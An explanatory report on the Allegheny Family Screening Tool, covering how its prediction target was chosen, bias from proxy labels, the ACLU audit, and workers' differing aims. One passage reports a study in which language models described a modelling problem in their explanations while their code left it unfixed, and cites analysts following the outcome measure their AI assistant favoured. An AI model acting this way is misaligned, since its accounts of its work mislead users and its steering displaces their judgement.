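# Whose Objectives an AI Decision Tool Should Serve When Workers, Model Targets and Agency Leadership Conflict

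## How a risk score reaches a frontline decision

A decision tool is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Courts use such tools in bail hearings, employers to sort job applications, and child protection agencies to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Whoever builds a tool has to pick an outcome for it to predict, but the worker who reads the prediction may have a different goal, and the managers who commissioned the tool may have a third. The best-documented example is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its child maltreatment hotline staff have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016.

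*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), published in the New York Times Magazine, describes an early call screened with the tool. On November 30, 2016, a preschool teacher called the hotline about a three-year-old girl. The girl had told him that a friend of her mother's had hurt his head at her home and lain on the floor bleeding and shaking. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. Timothy Byrne, the call screener, searched the county's database and found allegations against the family going back to 2008, including parental substance abuse, domestic violence, medical neglect and sexual abuse by an uncle. None had been substantiated, and the new report did not meet the legal minimum for opening an investigation.

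Byrne entered "Low risk" for the child's future wellbeing and "No safety threat" for the children's immediate safety. If the decision had been his alone, the case might have ended there, according to the Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, a reprint of Hurley's article. His last step was to click on the AFST icon, which showed the family's score as 19 on a scale from 1 (green) to 20 (red). Byrne was sceptical, but he and his supervisor sent the case for investigation.

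A caseworker, Emily Lankes, had 24 hours to see the children. She found a home with little furniture and no beds, food in the refrigerator, a mother who insisted she was off drugs, and three children who told her they had no worries. For two months after that visit, Lankes could not reach the mother. On 2 February, on her seventh call to the mother's drug treatment centre, Lankes learned that the mother had failed her last three tests. The office obtained an emergency order from a family-court judge and took the children from the home that day.

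### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania sorts reports into two legal classes before they reach the county. A Child Protective Services (CPS) report alleges abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly concern neglect, and the county may choose whether to *screen in* a report, which sends it for investigation, or *screen out* the report, which closes it without one. The tool calculates a score for both classes, but staff use it only for GPS reports. These have made up about 82% of referrals since the county began using the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

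The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the steps in April 2024. The screener records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant members of the household. The screener then looks up each person in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services, and runs the AFST once the referral is complete. Hotline staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Hurley found that screeners had at most an hour for each decision and usually took half that.

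At the hotline office studied in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the screener only makes a recommendation. A supervisor receives it with the case report and the score, then makes the decision or sends the report back for more information. For certain high and low scores, the software shows a notice instead of the number and fills in a default decision, which supervisors can change. From here on, *override* means any decision that goes against the tool's score or recommendation, whether or not the agency requires paperwork for it. Byrne and his supervisor would have overridden the tool if they had closed the case despite the score of 19.

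The score stays at the hotline and investigators and caseworkers never see it, so Lankes went to the house without knowing that the family had scored 19. The county withholds the score from investigators and caseworkers so that it cannot influence their judgment of whether maltreatment occurred or whether a child should leave home.

### What the number means

A *prediction target* is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. The AFST's target is removal. The model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child removed from the home within two years of the report. Removal is a proxy for serious abuse and neglect, which no agency can record directly.

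*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' technical report on version 2, describes how county records become a score. The developers began with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each for one child in one referral, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had screened the child in. They attached 451 variables to each record, covering the family's history with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services, along with birth records and the type of allegation. LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, kept 126 of them and gave each a weight. The weighted sum yields a predicted risk for each child. The developers then ranked the children by that risk and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 marks the 5% with the highest predicted risk.

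The score is therefore a rank. A 20 means that a child's predicted risk is higher than that of about 95% of referred children. It does not give the probability of removal, and removal may be far from certain even in the top band. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that, overall, removal followed within three months of a GPS report in 5.4% of cases. The score also describes one child rather than the whole family. If one child in a household scores 6 and another 15, the screener sees only the 15.

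The developers measured accuracy by how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that ended in removal than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Version 2 did so about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 74% for Black children and 77% for other children. The model does not include race itself as a variable.

Byrne was using version 1, which differed in two relevant ways. First, it did not use the allegation, so the 19 was based on the records of the people involved and not on what the teacher told him that afternoon. Second, it contained two models, one predicting removal and the other predicting whether a child whose report was screened out would be reported again within two years. The screen showed only the highest score across both models and all the children, so Byrne could not tell which model had produced the 19. Because the family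 had been reported repeatedly since 2008, the score may have been a prediction of another report rather than of removal. The developers dropped the second model in version 2, in late 2018.

The tool has changed little since. Screeners have used version 3 since July 2019, and Rittenhouse and her co-authors call it the most recent version in a paper they revised in May 2026. The county last widened its rule for low-risk reports in October 2019, to cover scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven, and the department described the same rule in 2024. The county's web page still described the AFST as in use in October 2026. The department's leadership has changed. Erin Dalton, who led the county's data analysis when the tool was introduced and later became director of human services, left in March 2026 to run New York City's Department of Social Services. Alex Jutca, the interim director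 since then, took the post permanently in September, according to WPXI's *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named* (2026).

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has not always described the score in the same way. On its 2026 web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". In another version of that page, it calls the score the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. The developers trained the current model to predict a child's removal, which is different from both. A child can suffer harm that no one reports, and a family can be involved with the agency for years without losing a child.

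### The parties and what they want from the score

A *decision objective* is what a person or agency is trying to achieve by a decision, including how they weigh different errors. The two errors in screening are leaving a child in danger and sending an investigator to a family that did not need one. Two people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether to screen it in, because one of them gives more weight to leaving a child in danger.

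Frontline workers are the people who decide individual cases, here the screeners and their supervisors. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Their study suggests that these workers want a score that helps them judge whether the allegation in front of them means that a child is unsafe.

Agency leadership means the managers who commission the tool, set the rules for its use and answer for the results. The department's leaders want fewer missed cases of likely maltreatment, fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and more consistent use of the county's data among screeners.

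Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the university team that developed the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, was a principal member. The developers want a score that predicts removal accurately, above all among the children at highest risk, and about equally well for Black children and others. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which finds that the tool narrowed racial gaps in screening. They disclose their role in developing the tool. That role is a reason to look for other evidence on whether the tool works, but less reason to doubt their account of how it works.

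The affected families have the most at stake but the least information about the process. An investigator may come to their home, speak to the children's teachers and relatives, and gather medical information. The mother in Byrne's case repeatedly asked Lankes why she was under investigation. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, the Associated Press reported in 2022. Parents and former foster children did question officials and developers at public meetings before the county adopted the tool. Sara Rose, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania, cautiously defended the arrangement to Hurley, saying that an investigation is intrusive but that the county was not using the score to take children away. In Byrne's case, however, the score led to an investigation that might not otherwise have taken place, and the investigation led to a removal.

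### Why rules leave room for judgement

An agency can seldom get its workers to pursue its objective simply by ordering them to. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, judges, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. He argued that these workers' decisions and routines, and the shortcuts they invent to cope with pressure, add up to the policy that the public receives. A family in Pittsburgh, for example, experiences a legislature's standard for neglect through a screener's interpretation of a phone call.

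In Lipsky's account, discretion survives because of the nature of the work. Human situations vary too much for a manual to anticipate them, and they often require workers to respond to the person as well as the category. The goals that legislators and managers set are vague or conflict with each other. In child protection, workers have to keep children safe and also keep families together, and no rule determines how to weigh one goal against the other. Workers also have little time, so they ration their attention and rely on rules of thumb.

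Managers still have reasons to narrow this discretion. They answer for the agency's overall results, while workers have to get through the day's cases in a way they can defend and bear. Managers also see little of how workers reach each decision. Before 2016, for example, Allegheny County expected screeners to review a family's records, Rittenhouse and colleagues write, but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not confirm that they had looked. The screeners almost never learned what became of the families.

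When the developers reviewed past decisions, they found that screeners had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk families and screened out 27% of the highest-risk ones. These figures were a large part of the case for a tool, but "risk" here is the model's own estimate, so they are evidence of error only if one accepts that the model predicts the right thing to screen for. Another of Hurley's figures does not depend on the model. Of 18 calls between 2010 and 2014 about children who were later killed or seriously injured by maltreatment, screeners had closed eight without an investigation. The office was screening out around half of all reports, so it screened out these worst cases almost as often as reports in general. Eighteen calls is a small sample, but the result helps explain why the people in charge wanted something firmer than individual judgement.

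Dalton gave the managers' view when she told Hurley that screeners wanted to look at the immediate allegation and not at the child's risk a year or two later: "They call it clinical decision-making. I call it someone's opinion." A score gives managers a single standard against which to compare each worker's decision in every case, which the managers Lipsky described mostly lacked. Adopting the score also settles what that standard measures, without much discussion.

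Dalton's complaint is partly about accuracy and partly about purpose. Byrne's "No safety threat" is consistent with the tool's score of 19 because it concerned the children's immediate safety, while the model ranked the family's records by what had happened to similar families over two years. His "Low risk" is harder to reconcile with the score because it was also an estimate about the future. But Byrne was estimating the risk to a child's wellbeing, and the model was predicting a removal or another report. Whose objective should the tool serve when the worker, the model's target and the agency's leaders conflict, and how would anyone tell whether it serves that objective well?

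The end of Byrne's case shows why the second question is hard even after someone has answered the first. If the score of 19 was a forecast of removal, it came true within ten weeks. But Lankes was calling the treatment centre only because the score had led to an investigation. If Byrne had closed the file, the mother might have failed the same three drug tests without anyone from the county asking about them, and the records would have shown no removal.

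## How a prediction target is chosen and what it leaves out

When the preschool teacher called, Byrne had to judge whether a three-year-old girl was at risk. A model cannot learn to answer that question from past cases, because the county's database does not record whether a child was at risk. So the developers had to replace the question with one they could answer from the records.

Allegheny County's developers had to decide what risk to the child they would predict, over what period, and whether to assume that the county would investigate or would not. They also needed a recorded event that was close to the harm they had in mind. A child welfare agency may record substantiated allegations, services to the family, new reports about the child, foster care placements and hospital admissions. The developers chose removal from home within two years, assuming that the county investigates. They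 labeled each past case 1 if a removal followed and 0 if it did not, and treated those labels as the correct answers.

### Why an accuracy test cannot check the target

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe this step in a notation that makes the choices easier to see. Y* is the outcome that people care about, such as serious maltreatment. Y is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for something that matters but that nobody records directly. Choosing Y already amounts to a model, which they call a measurement model:

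Ŷ* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y]

Ŷ* is the stand-in that developers choose for Y*, and F_m is the rule that produces it. The brackets list the inputs the rule may use. X is the records that the finished tool will also have. Z_r is information that the developers have but the tool in use will not, such as race where the law keeps it out of decisions. D is the decisions that workers made in past cases, and Y is one or more recorded outcomes. The rule may use D because past decisions affect which outcomes exist, and because some researchers build labels from decisions on which experts agree.

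The AFST's developers use the removal record as the label for each child the county screened in. Cases the county screened out have no label, and the developers leave them out of the training data.

Once the label is chosen, a second rule, Ŷ = F_p[X], predicts it from the records. A computer can learn this rule from past cases, but it cannot learn F_m that way because no past case includes the true value of Y*. F_m rests instead on the developers' assumptions, which they often leave unstated.

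Developers usually test a model on records that they kept out of its training. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), a paper by members of the AFST team, describes such a test from the first rebuild of the tool. The team trained candidate models on 32,086 records and held back 14,417. The test shows how well F_p predicts removal for the held-back children. It gives no information about F_m, because nobody knows the true Y* for those children either, so a model could predict every removal correctly and still predict maltreatment poorly.

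Among children whose records were held back for testing and who scored 20 on a copy of the version 1 model, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children were later removed. Judged by removals, the model underrated the risk to Black children relative to white children, and the team said it might rescale the scores by race. Rescaling would make the scores better forecasts of removal, but it would make them better forecasts of harm only if the agency and the courts remove Black and white children at the same level of danger. The removal data cannot show whether they do.

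### How data scientists choose

If accuracy cannot settle the choice of target, developers need other criteria. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about targets they had built. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is available. The interviewees started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried another. They weighed validity (whether the target captured what they meant) against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost and whether it would work elsewhere.

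The interviewees were stricter about predictive accuracy than about validity. Several had a hard cut-off for accuracy. One used 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, to decide whether to continue a project. They adjusted their standards for validity to the stakes and to what it would take to do better. One interviewee set out to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it was hard to predict. The interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already in the data. The aim was to demonstrate a new method, and the interviewee would have been more careful with a tool for clinics. The project still described its target as "health complications" after the switch.

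Managers and colleagues also influence the choice. Another interviewee built a measure of student engagement that combined several outcomes, and thought it more valid than any single one. The software engineers and product managers whose work it would assess distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data". Fifteen interviews cannot show how common such influence is, and none of the interviewees came from child welfare, but Allegheny County's leaders had a similar influence on the AFST.

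### Health costs in place of health needs

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in a target. One is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the label and the outcome it stands for. For example, developers of court tools use re-arrest as a label for reoffending, although police do not arrest everyone who reoffends and may arrest some groups more readily than others.

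The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied this algorithm, which was typical of an approach that affected millions of patients. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable target, since sicker people tend to need more care and health systems keep good cost records. But Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients as less in need of help.

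At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that an initial evaluation based on costs, the algorithm's label, suggested that it was well calibrated across racial groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same spending whatever the patient's race. The disparity appeared only when researchers used more direct measures of health.

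Cost was the wrong target for a programme meant to help the patients with the greatest health needs, though it would have been the right one for an insurer that wanted only to find its most expensive patients. The case has since become a standard warning about proxy labels, and researchers still use a synthetic version of its patient records to test new methods.

### When past decisions shape the records

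The remaining biases arise because workers' earlier decisions affect what the records contain. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only when someone made a certain decision. A court can see whether a defendant is arrested again before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Likewise, the AFST's developers could observe removals among children whom the county had investigated, but they had no comparable outcome for many screened-out children. They did check some screened-out children whom callers soon reported again and the county then investigated. Chouldechova and colleagues write that the models seemed to perform well on these children, but that they needed to do much more work to be sure about referrals as a whole.

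Selection bias makes this worse when the cases with known outcomes differ from the rest. Models that predict re-arrest have performed worse for groups whom judges had often refused bail, because the training data held fewer outcomes for them. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had the same problem with a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but only patients who had already looked sick to a doctor had test results, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team found no workable fix and abandoned the project.

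Intervention effects occur when a past decision changed the outcome itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the county has 100 families with similar records. It investigates and helps 80 of them, and callers later report 10% of those families again. It leaves the other 20 alone, and callers report 50% of those again. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 18%. But a screener deciding whether to close the next such case needs the rate for families left alone, which is 50%. The model would underestimate the risk for the families whom an investigation helps most.

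*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) writes the figure the screener needs as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for families with records X if the county does not intervene. A model trained on all families estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the county did. One remedy is to train only on families the county left alone. This works only if they include some families of every relevant kind and if, among families with the same records, nothing else influenced both the county's decision and the outcome.

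Confounding occurs when that last condition fails. Suppose a caller describes a danger that no database records, the screener sends an investigator because of it, and the child is later removed because of the same danger. If this happens mostly to families with few previous records, because families with many records get investigated anyway, the model learns that families with few records often lose their children. It then applies this pattern to families about whom no one has said anything alarming. Version 1 of the AFST was exposed to this problem because it used nothing from the allegation. Version 2 added the type of allegation, which captures part of what the screener hears.

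Analysts now also ask AI systems to build such models, and Zhang and Coston tested whether these systems account for the effect of past decisions on the outcomes. They gave 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of each task, a list of the variables and ten sample rows, then graded the code. Six models tested in August 2026 got none of 169 child welfare answers right without further guidance. Five newer models got 34 of 150 right, and 24 of those came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another 86 of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

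When given a plain description of how screening affects outcomes, the newer models reached at least 99%. They could do the right analysis, but mostly did not do it when given only the bare request. Analysts can therefore get the intended target by describing the problem, but those unaware of it may accept what the system proposes. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour.

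The AFST's training data covered only screened-in children, so the data did not mix investigated and uninvestigated families. Its score therefore predicts what will happen if the family is investigated, but a screener deciding whether to close a case also needs to know what may happen to the child if nobody visits. Only version 1's second model, which predicted whether a child would be reported again, covered screened-out children.

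### Why Allegheny County chose removal

Chouldechova and colleagues write that the second model was dropped largely because county leaders did not support it. People report families for many reasons, many of which do not call for child protection. After reviewing the model's scores on actual cases, the county concluded that the likelihood of another report was a poor guide to whether a report deserved an investigation. At the end of 2014, after the period covered by the training data, Pennsylvania also widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, which changed reporting patterns.

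The developers give two main reasons for choosing removal. First, the county records it directly, and they consider it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, hotline staff do not decide whether to remove a child. If the model had predicted whether workers would substantiate an allegation, a high score might have made a worker more inclined to substantiate it, which would have helped bring about the predicted outcome.

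The two-year period suits the developers' aim of having the score bring out "long arc" risk. Screeners work mainly from what the caller tells them. The developers reviewed cases that had ended in a critical incident and found many in which screeners had closed one report after another. Each closure was defensible by itself, but the full history suggested that the agency should have stepped in. The developers also warned that the tool could miss an acute danger described in the call, and gave this as a reason not to automate the decision.

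The main objection is that removal depends on the authorities' decisions. County staff investigate and seek the court order, and a judge grants it. If they remove children more readily from some families than from others where the danger is equal, the model will learn to give those families higher scores. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raises this objection in its audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, and asks how anyone can judge the tool's errors when it both predicts and influences the agency's own future actions.

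The developers' precautions answer part of this objection. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot directly influence whether they seek a removal. Every case in the training data had been investigated, so the model did not give families higher scores merely because the county had investigated them. But a high score can still contribute to a removal by prompting an investigation, as in Byrne's case. If developers train a later version on such cases, the earlier version's scores will have influenced which families are in the data.

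The developers' best evidence that the score tracks more than the agency's own behaviour comes from hospital records. Children who scored 20 had hospital encounters for injuries at a rate of 14.5 per 100, compared with 4.9 per 100 among children who scored 10 or less. The agency does not decide who gets injured, so this difference gives the target some support. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it on others. But the rates include injuries from any cause, and they cannot show that removal reflects maltreatment equally well for every group.

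*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) recommends also checking whether a model predicts something it should not, such as race or an outcome other than the intended one. A model can predict one reasonable proxy well and still fail this check.

### The ACLU's audit and the county's defence

The audit's main argument is that choices developers treat as technical can act as policy decisions. The ACLU obtained referral records for 2010 to 2014 from the county, along with the weights of the model in use in July 2021, a slightly updated version 2. It then changed some of the developers' choices and measured the effects.

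The county chose to show screeners only the highest score in a household. When the auditors looked at children one by one, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. Under this rule, however, 33% of Black households would have counted as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the gap.

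Other choices concerned the inputs. The model counted whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago, which a family cannot change. When the ACLU retrained the model without any of these "ever-in" variables, its accuracy on the developers' measure fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among referrals involving five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Both changes are small, but the first suggests that the model did not need these variables to be accurate, so the developers or the county had to decide on other grounds whether to use them.

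The ACLU opposes this use of prediction more generally, and its audit did not cover version 3, for which it had no training data. Like the developers, it also measured accuracy by how well a model predicts removal. Its results show that several models can predict the same target about equally well and still treat families differently, so choosing a target leaves many of the policy choices open.

The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. Its summary for general readers, *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, adds that the tool's designers did not respond either. The county had defended the tool earlier, after commissioning an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social work. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) responded to the review in *Ethical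 Analysis*, agreeing that the tool was more accurate than existing decisions and that not using the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself be ethically questionable.

This is a serious argument because screeners also make mistakes without the tool, and children and families bear the consequences. But "most accurate" here means most accurate at predicting the chosen outcome. The argument depends on removal being a good enough target, so it can't justify choosing that target. It also does little to justify including variables that barely affect accuracy.

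The county could also say that a hotline needs only a rough sorting of cases. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a low-quality proxy owes a justification, but accepts that a rough one may suit a first cut before a closer review. Hotline screening is such a first cut, because an investigator looks more closely before anyone removes a child. But the investigation itself intrudes on the family's life, so screening errors do more harm than they would if the closer review only meant rereading a file.

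### If the tool predicted removal perfectly

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment, the *oracle test*, to separate problems of accuracy from other problems. They imagine an oracle that can tell the screener with certainty whether each child will enter foster care, and consider which concerns about the tool would remain. Concerns about wrong forecasts of removal would disappear, but the developers themselves list four others that could remain.

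One problem is that removal is an imperfect measure of maltreatment. If the oracle had told Byrne that a court would remove the girl, he would still not have known how much danger she was in. She might also have been suffering harm that an investigator could not prove, even if the oracle had predicted no removal. Racial differences in reporting, screening and investigation may also make removal a more accurate measure of maltreatment for some groups than for others.

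A prediction also leaves out explanation. The oracle would not tell Byrne whether the danger lay in the mother's drug use, in the people who visited the home or in something else. A simple statistical model explains only slightly more. A reader can see which records raised the score, but not whether the things recorded caused the predicted outcome.

The county also would not learn from the oracle whether drug treatment or regular visits could prevent a removal. To find out, it would need to compare what happens to similar families with and without that help, which a model trained in the usual way to predict an outcome does not do.

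The last concern is the *omitted payoff*, which is anything a decision-maker cares about, rightly or wrongly, that the prediction target leaves out. A judge who could foresee every re-arrest would still have to weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk. A screener may want to send an investigator to a family whose child will never be removed, because the parents need services or because the child is unsafe now but the agency can fix the problem without a removal. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such an investigation may be justified even though it counts as a false positive when removal is the prediction target.

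## What frontline workers are trying to achieve

Nearly five years after Allegheny County introduced the AFST, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's hotline staff to learn what they were trying to achieve. This was the first in-depth study of how these workers use the score.

### The Allegheny study

The researchers visited the office twice within two weeks and used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher follows a worker like an apprentice and asks questions during the work. They observed nine call screeners taking 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. They interviewed all nine screeners and four supervisors, for an average of about 47 minutes each. Seven of these thirteen had done the same job without the tool and could compare the two experiences.

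Two or three researchers then labelled passages in each person's transcript and notes with short codes. They grouped the resulting 1,529 codes into broader and broader themes until four remained: information that workers have and the model lacks, what workers believe about the tool, the pressures they feel from the organisation, and the mismatch between the model's prediction and their own decision.

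The county gave the researchers access but had no part in the analysis. A study of thirteen people in one office can show how screeners reason, but not how common that reasoning is elsewhere. People can also be wrong about their own decisions. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched that screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low for the county's mandatory rule to apply.

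### Safety now or removal later

Screeners and supervisors said they base their decisions on evidence of immediate danger to the child. One worker said the risk of removal within two years sometimes did not feel "super relevant to the decision that is needed". A supervisor worried that screeners might take a high score to mean that a child was unsafe that day, but the screeners showed some awareness of the difference.

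*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, reports discussions with twelve of the same workers about ten ideas for redesigning the tool. All five workers who were asked agreed that the tool was predicting a different kind of risk from the one they judged themselves. One screener said that the question on a call is whether the child will be harmed, not whether the child will be removed. The screener added that the point of sending an investigator is usually to avoid a removal, though removal can be a good result in a severe case. By that reasoning, many investigations have gone well if the removal that the model predicted never happens.

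The workers disagreed about what to do with a long-term forecast. Some rejected screening on long-term risk, which they did not see as part of their job. Others were willing to consider it alongside immediate safety, as the designers intended, but did not know how to combine the two. They remembered little training beyond how to run the tool and view the score. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school. The score may be high because of the family's records, but the supervisor did not think that truancy put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk.

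Even so, all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure about a case.

### Distrust or disagreement

The department's leadership explained the gap as a lack of trust. Dalton told Hurley that it "is a process" to get screeners to trust that a score "is telling them something real". If that explanation is right, the screeners and the leaders want the same thing, but the screeners don't yet accept that the score helps them get it. Kawakami and colleagues also found some distrust, but concluded that it was only part of the problem. A worker could believe every score and still think a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for the decision.

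The difference matters because better training might overcome distrust, but it would not settle a disagreement about what the job is. To test which is at work, an agency could give one group of screeners strong evidence that the existing score predicts removal well, and give another group a new, equally accurate score that predicts serious harm within 90 days. If screeners distrust scores, the evidence should bring the first group's decisions closer to the tool, and the second group should be as wary of the new score as of the old one. If they disagree about what the job is, the evidence should barely change the first group's decisions, and the new score should influence the second group more than the old one did.

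A researcher could check this more easily with the oracle test, by describing a harmless-sounding report to screeners, telling them that a court will certainly remove the child eighteen months later, and asking what they would do. If screeners would still close the report, making the tool more accurate would not resolve their objection.

Kawakami and colleagues did not run such an experiment, but their interviews give some support to both explanations. The five workers who said the tool predicts a different risk were describing a difference in task. But workers also had reason to distrust the tool. One supervisor ran it several times on the same case and saw the score change from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the underlying information.

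Studies of other agencies suggest that workers care about whether a tool fits their practice. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at another child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the disruption that algorithms caused to their decisions and the agency's procedures. A simpler tool at the same agency, which supported caseworkers' own decisions and took account of what families had been through, led to better outcomes. But the agency had invested heavily in making that tool work, so its fit with the caseworkers' aims may not be the only reason it succeeded.

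Screeners may also focus on the immediate allegation because the law requires it. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies, then discussed the findings with 39 people in focus groups. Practitioners complained that the tool's output did not match the content of the referral or the statutory requirements. The report about the three-year-old girl, for instance, did not meet the legal minimum for an investigation, regardless of the family's history. A screener who sets aside a two-year forecast there may be following the statute rather than a personal view of the job.

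### How aims can differ

People may disagree about the task's time horizon, which outcome matters, how much weight to give each kind of error, or what the worker owes the person in the case. A change that would settle one of these disagreements may not help settle the others.

In the design interviews, a screener and a supervisor said they thought in days to months, whereas the AFST predicts two years ahead. Another supervisor would judge a screening decision only by what happened in the next 90 days, because later events, such as the death of a single mother, may have nothing to do with the decision. Managers may look further ahead. *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023) quotes a manager in Danish child protection who wanted to identify families while the children were infants or the mothers were pregnant.

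Medical models can also cause trouble when their records describe an earlier period than the one in which people have to act. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three Pennsylvania health departments a dashboard that mapped the predicted risk of fatal drug overdose. Its developers trained the model on the prescription records of more than five million patients, at a time when prescription opioids were a primary cause of overdose deaths in the state. Since then, a growing share of deaths has involved fentanyl and mixtures of drugs, which prescription records are less likely to capture. The officials saw uses for the dashboard, but they had to direct help to the places that needed it, and they doubted that the model would match the epidemic as it changed in their own areas.

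People can also agree on the period but want different outcomes. By 2021 Denmark's employment agency had built a model to predict which newly unemployed people were at risk of long-term unemployment. Naja Holten Møller and two colleagues held design workshops about such tools with caseworkers, data scientists and system developers. According to Kawakami and colleagues' summary of the study, the data scientists concentrated on predicting long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of help. The researchers questioned whether a job is always the right goal, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*. They suggested that quickly clarifying time frames might be a better goal for the most vulnerable clients.

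*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a later workshop where caseworkers voted on how an algorithm should help with decisions about a fictional client. About 35 caseworkers took part, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The client was 40, with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. For each of four decisions, the caseworkers voted on whether the algorithm should decide, advise or not be used. When the decision was whether to ease her into work with a gentle internship, 20 of the 21 who voted wanted advice from the algorithm. When it was whether to move her to a less demanding internship on health grounds, only 13 wanted advice, while seven wanted no algorithm and one would have let the algorithm decide.

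Yet the caseworkers struggled to understand the existing forecast of long-term unemployment and were unsure of its value. A forecast that this woman would be out of work for a year would not help a caseworker decide which internship to try. The votes suggest that the caseworkers did not distrust algorithms in general, although it is easier to welcome a tool that nobody has built. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of Canadian child welfare, similarly describes repeated calls by researchers to use public data to help workers decide what to do, instead of concentrating on prediction.

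The weight of errors is easiest to see in a bail hearing, where a judge either releases a defendant or keeps them in jail before trial. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant will be arrested again if released. Let *R* be the harm of releasing someone who is then arrested again, and *D* the harm of detaining someone who would not have been. Detention does less expected harm than release when

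*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*)

A judge who thinks the two errors equally bad should therefore detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. A judge who thinks a needless detention is three times as bad as the other error should detain only above 75%. If the risk is 60%, the first judge detains and the second releases, even if both accept the forecast as exact. Improving the model cannot resolve their disagreement, although the law can narrow it by limiting the grounds for detention. The same arithmetic applies to a screener's two errors.

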